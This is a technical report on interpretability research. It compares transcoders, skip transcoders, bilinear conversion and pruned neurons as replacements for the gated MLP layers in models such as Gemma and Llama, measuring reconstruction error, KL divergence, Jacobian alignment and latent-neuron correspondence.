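On images, SQS removes most of the bilinear network's extra loss, though the networks differ much less in accuracy than in loss. The language results are too similar to rank the functions. The transformer's vectors have only 128 entries, so this test provides little evidence about large models.

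### Converting a pretrained model

To turn TinyLlama-1.1B into a bilinear model by fine-tuning, Pearce and colleagues used the function

Swish_β(g) = g·sigmoid(βg),

which is SiLU when β = 1 and close to GELU when β = 1.7. At β = 0 the switch is stuck at ½ and each neuron computes ½gu, the quadratic term of the exact split. Lowering β to 0 therefore removes the other term, and further training has to make up for the loss.

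In an earlier experiment on the same model, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg reached the same loss after 105 million tokens of web text whether they set β to 0 immediately or lowered it gradually. The model's pretraining had used 3 trillion tokens. The table gives the loss on held-out text.

| Model | Tokens of fine-tuning | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original SwiGLU | none | 2.559 |
| SwiGLU, fine-tuned | 105 million | 2.294 |
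| Bilinear | 105 million | 2.450 |
| Bilinear | 500 million | 2.354 |

The bilinear model beats the original only because the original was never trained on this kind of text. It trails the fine-tuned SwiGLU model by 0.156 after equal training and by 0.060 after the longer run. By then, only the bilinear model was still improving.

In the later experiment, Pearce and colleagues lowered β to 0 over 120 million tokens and trained for another 280 million. These 400 million tokens were about 0.013% of the number used in the original training. The remaining loss gap was about 0.05, or roughly 5% higher perplexity. They tried only one schedule, on a single GPU, and expect a better schedule or longer training to narrow the gap. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, a model trained from the start with bilinear MLPs and a polynomial form of attention needed about 4% more data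 to match a standard model's loss.

A converted model can have nearly the same loss as the original and still work differently. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg warn that the fine-tuning may change the model's knowledge and circuits unpredictably, and they recommend using the bilinear model as well as studying it. Conversion therefore has the same weakness as a transcoder for explaining a deployed Gemma or Llama model, because the analyst studies a replacement and has to check separately that it computes what the original does.

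## Reconstruction error on Gemma and Llama

Transcoders with a skip connection can replace gated layers with a modest increase in the model's loss. In one set of measurements, the loss rose by 0.53% for Gemma 2 2B and 1.00% for Llama 3.2 1B. It is much less clear how much of this increase comes from the missing multiplication, because the available comparisons between gated and ungated MLPs also use different models.

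### Loss with a transcoder in place

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared sparse autoencoders, plain transcoders and skip transcoders. Each autoencoder receives the MLP's true output and reconstructs it. The skip transcoder computes

W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + W_skip x + b_dec.

W_dec and W_skip start at zero and b_dec starts at the average MLP output, so training begins with an FVU of about 1. Paulo and colleagues trained the replacements on 8 billion tokens to minimise squared error. The table shows the resulting increase in cross-entropy loss, measured over 500,000 tokens.

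| Model | MLP | Latents | k | Autoencoder | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Ungated | 32,768 | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 160M | Ungated | 32,768 | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia 410M | Ungated | 65,536 | 32 | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SwiGLU | 131,072 | 32 | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | GeGLU | 131,072 | 32 | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

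For a model with a loss of 2.5, an increase of 1% is 0.025, which corresponds to about 2.5% higher perplexity.

The table has no plain transcoder results for either gated model, so it cannot isolate the effect of gating. The skip transcoder results show no consistent pattern. At k = 32, the loss increase is smaller for Gemma than for Pythia 160M, but larger for Llama. Even a consistent difference would be hard to attribute to gating, because the models also differ in size, depth and training data. Some of the differences may be noise, since the plain transcoder's loss increase grew from 1.23% to 1.46% when k doubled, even though more active latents should reduce the error.

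The MLP's output may be hard to write as a sparse sum, and it may be hard to compute from the input. Both difficulties apply to a transcoder, but only the first applies to an autoencoder, since the vector it receives already contains the products. This makes the autoencoder a useful baseline. On both gated models the skip transcoder beats the autoencoder, with a loss increase that is a third smaller on Llama and two-thirds smaller on Gemma. This would be good evidence that computing the products is not the main difficulty if the autoencoder also had a skip connection, but it can't have one because a linear map from the MLP's output to itself could copy the output.

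### A plain transcoder for a gated model

For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained plain transcoders on every layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with 16,384 latents and a JumpReLU encoder. At the same L0, these transcoders raised the model's loss more than autoencoders trained on the MLP's output did. Dunefsky and colleagues had found the opposite on GPT2-small.

Lieberum and colleagues suggest gated MLPs as one possible reason for the reversal. They also suggest that JumpReLU or other training details may help autoencoders more than transcoders, or that one of the two implementations may contain an error. The results for Pythia 160M weaken the gating explanation, because its MLPs are ungated and the plain transcoder still did worse than the autoencoder at both values of k.

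The dictionary's size may also have contributed. Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons per layer, so 16,384 latents are slightly too few to give every neuron one latent for each sign. An autoencoder does not have to reproduce the neurons' responses to the input, so a small dictionary may hurt it less.

In one study of Gemma 2 2B, a plain transcoder did worse than an autoencoder, while in another, a skip transcoder did much better than an autoencoder. This contrast suggests that the skip connection matters a lot, although the two studies also used different encoders, widths and training data.

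### What a skip connection can remove from a product

A linear map cannot multiply two features, but it can reproduce part of their product. Write each feature as its mean plus a deviation, x = m + a and y = n + b. Then

xy = mn + na + mb + ab.

The output bias can supply the constant mn, and the skip connection can supply na + mb, which is linear in the deviations, so only ab, the product of the deviations, requires latents.

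If x and y are independent with standard deviations s and t, the variance of the product is

n²s² + m²t² + s²t².

With means of 2 and standard deviations of 1, this is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, and a linear map captures 8/9 of it. The fraction falls to two-thirds with means of 1, and to zero with means of 0, because the first two terms vanish.

The remaining part, ab, is equally hard to approximate in every case because its variance is 1 whatever the means are. With means of 2, the best linear approximation is 2x + 2y − 4. At x = y = 3 it gives 8 instead of 9, and at x = 3 and y = 1 it gives 4 instead of 3. Its FVU is only 0.11, yet it captures no interaction between the features, because raising x by 1 always adds 2, whatever y is. A low FVU is therefore weak evidence that a replacement reproduces the products in a gated layer.

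A linear map can capture more of a SwiGLU neuron's output when the gate is usually open. The share is 12%, as given earlier, when g and u are independent standard normal variables. It rises to about 76% if g has a mean of 2, because the neuron then behaves roughly like a fixed multiple of u. A skip connection should therefore help most with neurons whose gates are usually open.

Paulo and colleagues added the skip connection for a different reason. With k = 32, a plain transcoder's output on any token is its output bias plus a combination of 32 decoder directions, while the output of a Gemma 2 2B layer has 2,304 entries. The skip connection is a full linear map, which removes this restriction. Ungated layers have the same problem, so an improvement from a skip connection is not a sign of gating. The restriction may explain why the skip connection also reduced the loss increase on the ungated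 Pythia 160M, by 41% at k = 32.

For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders for every layer both with and without a skip connection. The skip connection improved the trade-off between FVU and L0 for both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders. They attribute this to the additional parameters and to the latents no longer having to imitate the linear part of the layer. The parameters seem the less likely cause in a wide transcoder, because in Gemma 3 4B the skip connection adds only about 6.6 million to the roughly 1.3 billion that a transcoder with 262,144 latents already has.

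The skip connection makes the transcoder more accurate but leaves part of the output unexplained by the latents. The latents do not seem to become harder to interpret. Paulo and colleagues gave a language model a written explanation of each latent and had it judge highlighted tokens in text. On Pythia 160M, its accuracy was 86.4% for the skip transcoder and 85.4% for the plain one.

### How low FVU gets on gated layers

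Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the FVU of a published transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B, a gated model, while working out which encoder the transcoder used. It has a skip connection and 131,072 latents. About two-thirds of the way through the model, its FVU was 0.15 with a TopK encoder that keeps 32 latents and 0.99 with a plain ReLU, so they concluded that it used TopK. The linear approximation in the example with means of 2 has a slightly lower FVU, so an FVU of 0.15 does not by itself show that the latents reproduce any products.

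Some of this error probably comes from imperfect training. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained student GeGLU layers to imitate the GeGLU layer at position 17 in Gemma 3 4B, using about 330 million tokens. A student with the original 10,240 neurons could in principle copy the layer exactly, but its FVU was 0.023. A student with 1,280 neurons, an eighth as many, had an FVU of 0.152. The Llama transcoder's FVU is about the same, but the transcoder imitates a different model and has to be sparse, while the student does not.

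Training choices also affect the error. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes transcoders with 40,960 latents for instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B. Judged by FVU, keeping only the 64 largest activations (k = 64) worked better than other values of k or a penalty on the sum of the activations.

FVU can also depend heavily on which tokens researchers include. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 131,072 latents and k = 128, trained on 10 billion tokens over four epochs. The training data excluded the special token at the start of each text because it made training unstable. Shabalin and Piotrowski exclude the first two positions when measuring FVU and KL divergence, and found extreme neuron activations in the first eight positions of documents in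 Gemma 3 4B.

A few such tokens can dominate the variance. Suppose one token in 1,000 has an output of size 100 and the rest have outputs of size 1. The squared sizes are 10,000 for that token and 999 in total for the rest, so that token accounts for about 91% of the sum. A transcoder's FVU could then depend mostly on how well it reproduces this one token. Leaving these tokens out makes FVU more informative about ordinary text, but also removes the cases where a gated neuron's product is largest.

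*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* describes its transcoders as reconstructing the residual stream after the MLP, which also includes the outputs of earlier layers. An FVU for that target would not be comparable with one for the MLP's output alone.

### Replacements that contain a multiplication

If the missing multiplication is a serious problem, adding one to the replacement should reduce the error. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, designed a replacement of this kind, the Mixture of Decoders. It computes

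(Cᵀa) ⊙ (Dᵀz).

Here z contains the hidden units of an ordinary MLP, about as many as in the original layer, and all of them can be active. The vector a contains the activations of a much larger set of units, only k of which are active on each token. Each active unit contributes a row of C, and the sum of these rows multiplies the MLP's output entry by entry. The sparse units therefore rescale the output, while a transcoder's latents can only add fixed directions.

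Oldfield and colleagues trained this layer, plain transcoders and skip transcoders on GPT-2, two Pythia models and Llama 3.2 3B. They used the same 480 million tokens of web text for each and gave the new layer about as many parameters as the plain transcoder. The new layer preserved the model's loss better than either kind of transcoder on all four models, at every level of sparsity they tested. GPT-2 and Pythia have ungated MLPs, so the advantage is not specific to gated layers.

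Oldfield and colleagues ran a second experiment, more informative about gating, in which they fixed k at 32 and varied how the layer computes z. On Llama, the normalised squared error was almost ten times larger with a ReLU or GELU encoder than with a SwiGLU encoder. On the ungated models, replacing the original GELU with ReLU at most roughly doubled the error. Leaving out the gate on a gated layer therefore increased the error much more than using the wrong activation function on an ungated one.

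This is the most direct evidence that a gated layer is hard to imitate without multiplying two projections of its input, but it does not measure how much a transcoder loses. With a SwiGLU encoder of the original size, the new layer could nearly copy Llama's MLP by keeping one sparse unit active at a constant level. Oldfield and colleagues found that their trained layers tend to use one sparse unit on every token for a common transformation. A transcoder has no dense hidden layer and compensates for its simpler units by having far more of them. The new layer also gives up some interpretability for its accuracy, because each of its sparse units acts on the output of thousands of dense neurons.

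### Keeping the strongest neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski kept the model's own neurons but used only the k strongest on each token. Each of these neurons still multiplies its gate and up projections exactly. The pruned layer is as sparse as a transcoder, so the comparison shows how well a few exact products approximate the original layer relative to a few latents.

Without further training, the pruned neurons give a high KL divergence on Gemma 3 4B. Their FVU exceeds 1, which means that predicting the average output would be more accurate. Shabalin and Piotrowski think the model's second normalisation probably causes the high FVU. Removing neurons changes the output's direction, and normalisation then stretches the result back to roughly full length. If two vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity below 0.5, the squared distance between them exceeds the squared length of either.

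They correct the pruned output y with a trained linear map,

ŷ = W_recon y + b,

which starts as the identity. This is a small change compared with training a transcoder, since the map is only as large as a skip connection. They trained it for 10,000 steps on a combination of FVU and KL divergence from the original model. They also tried adding a skip connection from the layer's input, and then an extra linear term for each active neuron.

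The comparison covered Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and its results had the same pattern on all of them.

| Replacement | FVU | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a linear map | Higher than transcoders | Lower than transcoders |
| Neurons with a linear map and a skip connection | Lower than transcoders | Lower than transcoders |
| Neurons with both and a term for each neuron | Equal to the version above or lower | Lower than transcoders |

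The most surprising result, in the first row, is that pruned neurons with a linear map reproduce the MLP's output less accurately than transcoders do but keep the model's predictions closer to the original. The extra terms in the other two versions improved FVU without improving KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behavior.

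Suppose, for example, that the MLP's output varies along two directions, with a variance of 9 along the first and 1 along the second, and that later layers use only the second. A replacement that reproduces only the first direction has an FVU of 0.1 but loses all the information that later layers use, while one that reproduces only the second has an FVU of 0.9 and leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

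Some transcoders do better on the replacement score, a measure that circuit analysts use. It is the share of the influence on a prediction that an attribution graph traces through latents or neurons rather than through reconstruction errors. At an L0 between 10 and 100, the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders scored higher than pruned neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. A perfect replacement would score 1, and the Gemma transcoders' median score fell from 0.62 in Gemma 3 1B to 0.49 in Gemma 3 27B.

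### How fair the comparison is

The main objection to the KL result is that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear map partly to reduce KL divergence, while researchers usually train transcoders only to reduce reconstruction error. The pruned neurons therefore had direct practice at the task on which they won. McDougall and colleagues describe a way to give transcoders the same practice, which they applied to a select few of their models. After ordinary training, they briefly fine-tune on

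(MSE + αβ·KL) / (1 + β), where α = MSE/KL.

MSE is the mean squared error, α rescales the KL term to match it in size, and β sets the KL term's relative weight. For example, if the squared error is 0.2 and the KL divergence is 0.05, α is 4. Setting β = 1 then gives the two terms equal weight. A fair test would fine-tune the transcoders this way for the same 10,000 steps. It could also train the neurons' linear map on FVU alone, to measure how much of the neurons' advantage comes from the products they keep.

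The training text may also favour the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the corrections on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and evaluated every replacement on the same collection. McDougall and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders on text similar to Gemma's training data.

The skip connection may give the neurons an advantage in the FVU comparison. The corrected neurons have a lower FVU than the transcoders only when they have a skip connection, and most of the transcoders in the study appear not to have one. The comparison with neurons that have a linear map alone is a better guide, and it shows that the transcoders are more accurate.

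KL divergence is an average over ordinary text, so a computation that matters only for rare phrases barely affects it. A lower KL divergence therefore doesn't prove that the rest of what a transcoder reconstructs is useless. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security", and picked the best single transcoder latent and the best single neuron for each from the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. The text that most strongly activated the chosen latent contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with none for the chosen neurons. Some of the extra detail in a transcoder may be useful to an analyst even if it has little effect on predictions on average.

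The pruned neurons also lack the fixed connections that make transcoders useful for circuit analysis, because each neuron still multiplies two values computed from the input. Their lower KL divergence therefore does not show that a layer with a transcoder's simpler form could do equally well.

### The missing comparison

These experiments cannot show how much of a transcoder's error comes from gating. Paulo and colleagues have no plain transcoders for gated models. Oldfield and colleagues trained the same kinds of replacement on gated and ungated models, but those models differ in many other ways. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied only gated models, so pruned neurons might have the same advantage in KL divergence on GPT-2 or Pythia, whose MLPs have no multiplicative gate to preserve.

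A controlled test would train the same language model twice, once with gated MLPs and once with ungated ones, and fit transcoders to both. The two models would need the same training data and number of parameters, so the gated one would have fewer but more complex neurons. The transcoders would need the same width, L0, encoder and training. Nobody appears to have published such a test, although suitable pairs of models exist, such as Zhao and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter models.

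Training autoencoders on the MLP outputs of both models would make the result easier to interpret. If the gated model's outputs were harder to write as sparse sums, its autoencoders would also have larger errors. If only its transcoders had larger errors, the extra error would more likely come from approximating the products in the gated MLP. Skip transcoders would show how much of that extra error a linear map can remove.

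## Whether the transcoder responds to changes as the MLP does

An accurate transcoder can still respond differently from the MLP when one feature in the input changes. Suppose an MLP multiplies two features, A and B, that always have the same strength in the training text. A transcoder can then approximate the product with small error from A alone, because AB equals A² on every example. But if an analyst removes B from an input where both features have strength 1, the MLP's product falls to 0 while the transcoder's approximation stays near 1.

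Analysts use transcoders to predict the effects of edits to a model, so it matters for circuit analysis whether a transcoder responds to changes as the MLP does. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) call the degree to which a replacement's response to perturbations matches the original model's "mechanistic faithfulness". They point out that a transcoder with zero error on its training text could still have learned a different function, with large errors on other inputs.

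### The two Jacobians

A small change δ in a layer's input changes its output by about Jδ, where J is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of its first derivatives.

In a gated MLP, the gradient of a neuron's activation is σ′(g)·u times its gate row plus σ(g) times its up row. Stacking these gradients as the rows of a matrix and multiplying by W_down gives the Jacobian,

J_MLP = W_down [diag(σ′(g) ⊙ u) W_gate + diag(σ(g)) W_up],

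where diag(v) is the matrix with the entries of v on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

In a transcoder, a latent f with encoder direction e_f and decoder direction d_f changes by e_f·δ if it is active and not at all if it is inactive. The Jacobian is therefore

J_TC = Σ d_f e_fᵀ, summed over the active latents.

This holds for ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders, as long as the change is too small to switch any latent on or off. A skip connection adds the matrix W_skip.

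Each Jacobian is a sum with one term per hidden unit, and each term is an output direction times an input direction. A latent's input direction is always its encoder, while a neuron's is the gradient of its activation, which depends on g and u. The table shows this for a SwiGLU neuron whose gate and up rows are orthogonal and have length 1.

| g | u | Activation | Weight on gate row | Weight on up row | Angle from gate row |
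|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.19 | 2.78 | 0.73 | 15° |
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 | 2.18 | 2.86 | 53° |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.43 | 0.54 | 2.86 | 79° |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 | −2.18 | 2.86 | 127° |

A latent that reads the sum of the two rows, with no threshold, is active at an angle of 45° in all four cases. In the last case, raising g makes the latent more active but pushes the neuron's activation further below zero. Doubling g and u from 3 and 2 to 6 and 4 also roughly doubles the neuron's sensitivity to each, while a latent's slope stays the same.

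### The limit set by rank

Each active latent adds a rank-1 matrix to the transcoder's Jacobian, J_TC, so without a skip connection the rank of J_TC is at most the number of active latents. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the sparser of two Gemma Scope 2 transcoders has an L0 of 47, and the input has 2,560 dimensions. On a token with 47 active latents, small input changes in at least 2,513 independent directions have no effect on the transcoder's output. The MLP's Jacobian can have full rank, since the layer has 10,240 neurons and few have a gradient of exactly zero.

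Shabalin and Piotrowski calculate how much this limit costs. They measure Jacobian alignment, the cosine similarity between the two matrices when each is treated as one long vector. The matrix of rank r with the highest alignment to J_MLP keeps its r largest singular values, s₁ to s_r, and drops the rest. Its alignment is

√((s₁² + … + s_r²) / (s₁² + s₂² + …)).

No transcoder with r active latents and no skip connection can exceed this ceiling. For 47 latents, the ceiling would be 0.14 if all 2,560 singular values were equal, and 0.95 if the largest 47 made up 90% of the sum of squares.

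A skip connection removes the limit on the Jacobian's rank, but it adds the same matrix to the Jacobian on every token. For Gaussian inputs, Stein's lemma implies that the best linear approximation of a layer is its average Jacobian. A skip connection can therefore reproduce the MLP's average response, but only latents can reproduce how the response varies with the input.

### Accurate values with inaccurate slopes

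Even without a rank limit, a sum of ReLU latents approximates derivatives less accurately than values. The product xy has derivative y with respect to x and x with respect to y, but the two-square construction approximates each parabola with straight segments. The slope of each segment is constant, while the slope of the parabola keeps changing. Halving the segments' length divides the largest error in value by 4 but the largest error in slope only by 2.

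When x and y are independent and uniform on [−1, 1], the FVU with 4m latents is 1/(10m⁴) for the product and 1/(2m²) for its two derivatives.

| Latents | FVU of the product | FVU of its derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 8 | 0.6% | 12.5% |
| 20 | 0.016% | 2% |

A reconstruction error that looks acceptable can therefore hide a poor match in how the layer responds.

### Alignment on Gemma 3

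Shabalin and Piotrowski measured Jacobian alignment on 64 passages of web text, each 128 tokens long, leaving out the first three positions. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's alignment with the MLP was about 0.3. Neuron-aligned latents, with a threshold of 0.7, also reached about 0.3 on their own, while the remaining latents reached only about 0.05, although they account for more than a third of activations in that layer.

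The squared alignment is the share of the MLP's squared derivatives that a replacement can explain when scaled optimally, which is 9% for the whole transcoder and 0.25% for the latents that are not neuron-aligned. Both alignments are well above chance, since two unrelated random matrices of this size would typically have an alignment within about 0.0004 of zero. The two groups' alignments do not sum to the whole transcoder's. If the groups' Jacobians were orthogonal and equally large, for example, the whole transcoder's alignment would be (0.3 + 0.05)/√2, or about 0.25, so adding the second group would make the match slightly worse.

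Neuron-aligned latents have an advantage partly because of how they are defined. J_MLP is a sum with one term per neuron, and a latent with nearly the same input and output directions as a neuron matches that neuron's term whenever both are active. The low alignment of the other latents does not follow from the definition, because a latent that matches no single neuron could still align well by capturing a direction that many neurons compute together. Shabalin and Piotrowski expected any latent that models specific structure in the MLP to contribute something, but found that the latents not aligned with neurons contribute very little.

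The pattern was similar across layers and in all six transcoders tested this way, which cover Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B at two levels of sparsity. Latents that are not neuron-aligned had an alignment of around 0.1 in nearly every layer, with an unexplained change in the last few.

Shabalin and Piotrowski pruned the MLP's neurons, keeping as many on each token as the transcoder had active latents. The pruned neurons matched the MLP better than the transcoder did, with alignment 0.1 to 0.2 higher in late layers, and they needed no training. Each neuron, like each latent, adds a matrix of rank 1, so both replacements have the same maximum alignment. The pruned neurons achieved most of that maximum, and Shabalin and Piotrowski judge that there is little left to gain. If the neurons reach 0.4 to 0.5 where the transcoder reaches 0.3, and the maximum is only slightly higher, then rank accounts for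 most of the transcoder's shortfall from a perfect match.

The gap between the transcoder and the pruned neurons has at least two possible causes. The neurons' input directions change with g and u, while the latents' directions are fixed. The transcoder may also have learned the wrong directions. An experiment could separate these causes by keeping the same neurons but replacing each gradient with the neuron's effective encoder. If alignment barely fell, fixed directions would not be the main cause.

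The measure is also sensitive to scaling. In many layers of Gemma 3, fewer than ten neurons or latents point along the weights of the normalisation after the MLP. These would dominate the cosine similarity, so Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians taken before the normalisation. They did not apply the measure to TopK transcoders.

They also looked at two cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a latent writes to later layers, the less it resembles its closest neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But the correlation alone is weak evidence, because a latent that correctly combined computations from several layers would also differ from any single neuron.

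### Larger changes

A Jacobian describes only the response to very small input changes. A larger change can open a neuron's gate or push a latent across its threshold. A JumpReLU latent's output jumps at the threshold, and the Jacobian does not include this jump.

Ameisen and colleagues tested larger changes on an 18-layer research model at Anthropic, mainly with cross-layer transcoders. They added the transcoder's reconstruction errors back in as constants and held the attention patterns fixed, so the original and the replacement agreed exactly before any change. They then applied the same perturbation to both and compared the resulting changes in their internal activations. One layer after the perturbation, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared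 error of exactly 0.4, so the mismatch there may be mostly in direction.

These results are not comparable to the alignment of 0.3 on Gemma, although they look much better. The residual stream probably carries much of the original perturbation forward unchanged in both models, which raises the similarity even if the MLP and transcoder respond differently.

The differences grew over later layers. The direction of the change became gradually less accurate, and its size could be badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the size errors arise because the replacement model holds the normalisation factors constant. Single-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities. Their squared error was lower after one layer, but it then accumulated slightly faster in the largest single-layer transcoders.

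Coarser predictions were more accurate. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each latent in turn and measured the effect on later latents. The rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72, so an analyst can often identify which latents influence one another without being able to predict the exact size of an effect.

### Larger dictionaries

Adding latents does not necessarily make a transcoder more faithful. Ameisen and colleagues saw signs of slightly worse faithfulness in their largest dictionaries. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found a clearer decline on the same 18-layer model. They compared transcoders with a replacement made of many small linear maps, only a few of which are active on each token. At the same L0, the transcoders had substantially lower Jacobian alignment, which fell as the transcoders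 got larger.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the lower alignment to rank. Each active latent adds 1 to the rank of the Jacobian, while each active linear map in their best configuration adds between 32 and 512. At equal L0, the linear maps therefore have far more capacity to match the MLP's Jacobian. But rank does not explain why alignment declines with size, because rank depends on the number of active latents, not the total number.

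One possible explanation is that larger transcoders become more like lookup tables, by learning latents for increasingly specific cases. Lindsey and colleagues mention latents for single addition facts, such as one for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. A finer lookup table approximates a product more accurately, but its output is constant within each cell, so its derivatives there are zero however many cells it has. A larger transcoder could likewise predict the MLP's output more accurately but respond less accurately to small changes.

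Accuracy may also stop improving as transcoders get larger. When Lindsey and colleagues scaled transcoders up to about 10 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, reconstruction error appeared to level off, though they say poor tuning could be the reason.

This report treats the type of MLP in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the 18-layer model as unknown, so these results show problems with transcoders in general and cannot be attributed to gating.

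### A false latent in a toy model

Gating is not necessary for a transcoder to learn the wrong mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a layer that returns the absolute value of each input entry. Two ReLU units compute this exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A transcoder can copy this layer perfectly. Training produced almost exactly this solution when most input entries were zero and the rest were random numbers between −1 and 1.

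Olah then replaced some of the training examples with copies of one input, p, whose first three entries are 1 and the rest 0. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a latent that responds specifically to p and outputs p, a mechanism the original layer doesn't have. The latents for the three separate entries also rotated so that they were no longer active on p.

The sparsity penalty favors this false solution because it needs only one active latent on p, while the correct solution needs three. Whether the false latent appeared depended on the product of the penalty's strength and how often p was repeated.

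For example, a latent with activation ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) that writes its activation to each of the first three outputs matches the true output exactly on p. If the first entry falls from 1 to 0.7, the true output is (0.7, 1, 1), but this latent gives (0.7, 0.7, 0.7). On these three entries, the true Jacobian is the identity and the latent's Jacobian is all ones, so their alignment is 0.58.

That is also the ceiling for a single latent, √(1/3) ≈ 0.58, because the true Jacobian has three equal singular values. A transcoder can therefore reach the rank ceiling with a mechanism that the original layer does not have. A high score relative to the ceiling is good evidence of faithfulness only if the L0 is large enough to allow the correct mechanism.

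### Training on the Jacobian

Olah's proposed remedy is to add the squared difference between the Jacobians to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖².

Calculating both matrices in full for every token would take a lot of compute. Instead, training can multiply their difference by a random vector v and use the squared length of the result. If the entries of v are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of this squared length over v equals the full penalty. Each sample requires only the two layers' responses to a small change along v.

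In the toy model, this removed the false latent, but the latents for the three repeated entries remained slightly rotated. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and warns that a transcoder could satisfy the penalty without learning the right mechanism. A latent with large weights and a very negative bias can contribute a large derivative while barely active, so a sparsity penalty based on activation size would do little to discourage it.

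On a gated layer, the penalty could discourage false latents but could not produce an exact match, because J_TC stays constant until a latent switches on or off.

Olah also argues against aiming for a perfect match, because of superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. If one active feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other features, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value for the active feature and nine small ones for the other features, which are absent from the input. A transcoder that reproduced the nine small values would be modelling a side effect of shared neurons.

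If the large singular value were 3 and the others were 1, a single latent that captured the feature perfectly would have an alignment of only √(9/18), or 0.71. So the alignment can be well below 1 even when the explanation of the layer is good. This makes the overall result of 0.3 on Gemma less worrying, but it does not explain the 0.05 for latents that are not neuron-aligned. If those latents captured features spread over many neurons, they should match the large singular values and therefore have a high alignment, even without resembling any single neuron.

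## How many latents a gated layer takes in practice

In theory, a transcoder can approximate each gated neuron with two latents, one for each sign, and needs more only to approximate the product more closely. Published transcoders are much wider. Layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, and the wider Gemma Scope 2 transcoders have 262,144 latents, or about 26 per neuron. In one of them, roughly two latents per neuron closely match the neuron's weights. The purpose of the others is less clear and depends on how researchers train the transcoder.

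### Latents that match a neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski count a latent as neuron-aligned if its encoder and decoder similarities both pass a threshold, which is 0.6 in some measurements and 0.7 in others. A latent is unlikely to pass either threshold by chance, since the closest of 20,480 random directions in 2,560 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.08.

The stricter threshold seems safer. Shabalin and Piotrowski took latents whose decoders matched a neuron and tested how well the neuron's activation predicts when the latent is active, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The median score was 0.96 for latents with encoder similarities between 0.7 and 0.85, but only 0.32 for those between 0.5 and 0.7. Only 15 latents fell in the lower range, but a latent with a similarity of 0.65 may well behave differently from its neuron.

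In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the sparser Gemma Scope 2 transcoder has a median of two neuron-aligned latents for each matched neuron, and a mean of 2.5. A matched neuron usually has one latent for each sign, and occasionally a second copy. This is close to what the theory predicts.

Narrower transcoders leave out some neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their own TopK transcoders with k = 64 for this layer and measured how many neurons had at least one latent with a matching decoder.

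| Latents | Neurons matched at 0.7 | Neurons matched at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 78% | 56% |
| 65,000 | 87% | 72% |
| 128,000 | 90% | 78% |
| 256,000 | 93% | 86% |
| 1 million | 93% | 85% |

Widening the transcoder beyond 256,000 latents did not match any more neurons. This test does not use the encoder, and it counts a neuron as matched even if only one sign has a matching latent. When both encoder and decoder had to be above 0.7, the transcoder with 256,000 latents had about 14,200 neuron-aligned latents, or 1.4 per neuron, so many neurons must lack a close match for at least one sign.

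### Differences between models and layers

The next table covers published transcoders about two-thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6. The fourth column is the number of neuron-aligned latents divided by the number of neurons in the layer, including unmatched neurons. The last column is the share of all latent activations that come from neuron-aligned latents.

| Model | Neurons | Dictionary width | Aligned latents per neuron | Share of activations |
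|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 262,144 | 2.2 | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 262,144 | 2.3 | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 262,144 | 2.7 | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 262,144 | 4.5 | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | 131,072 | 1.9 | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 32,768 | 0.9 | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 131,072 | 1.5 | 59.2% |

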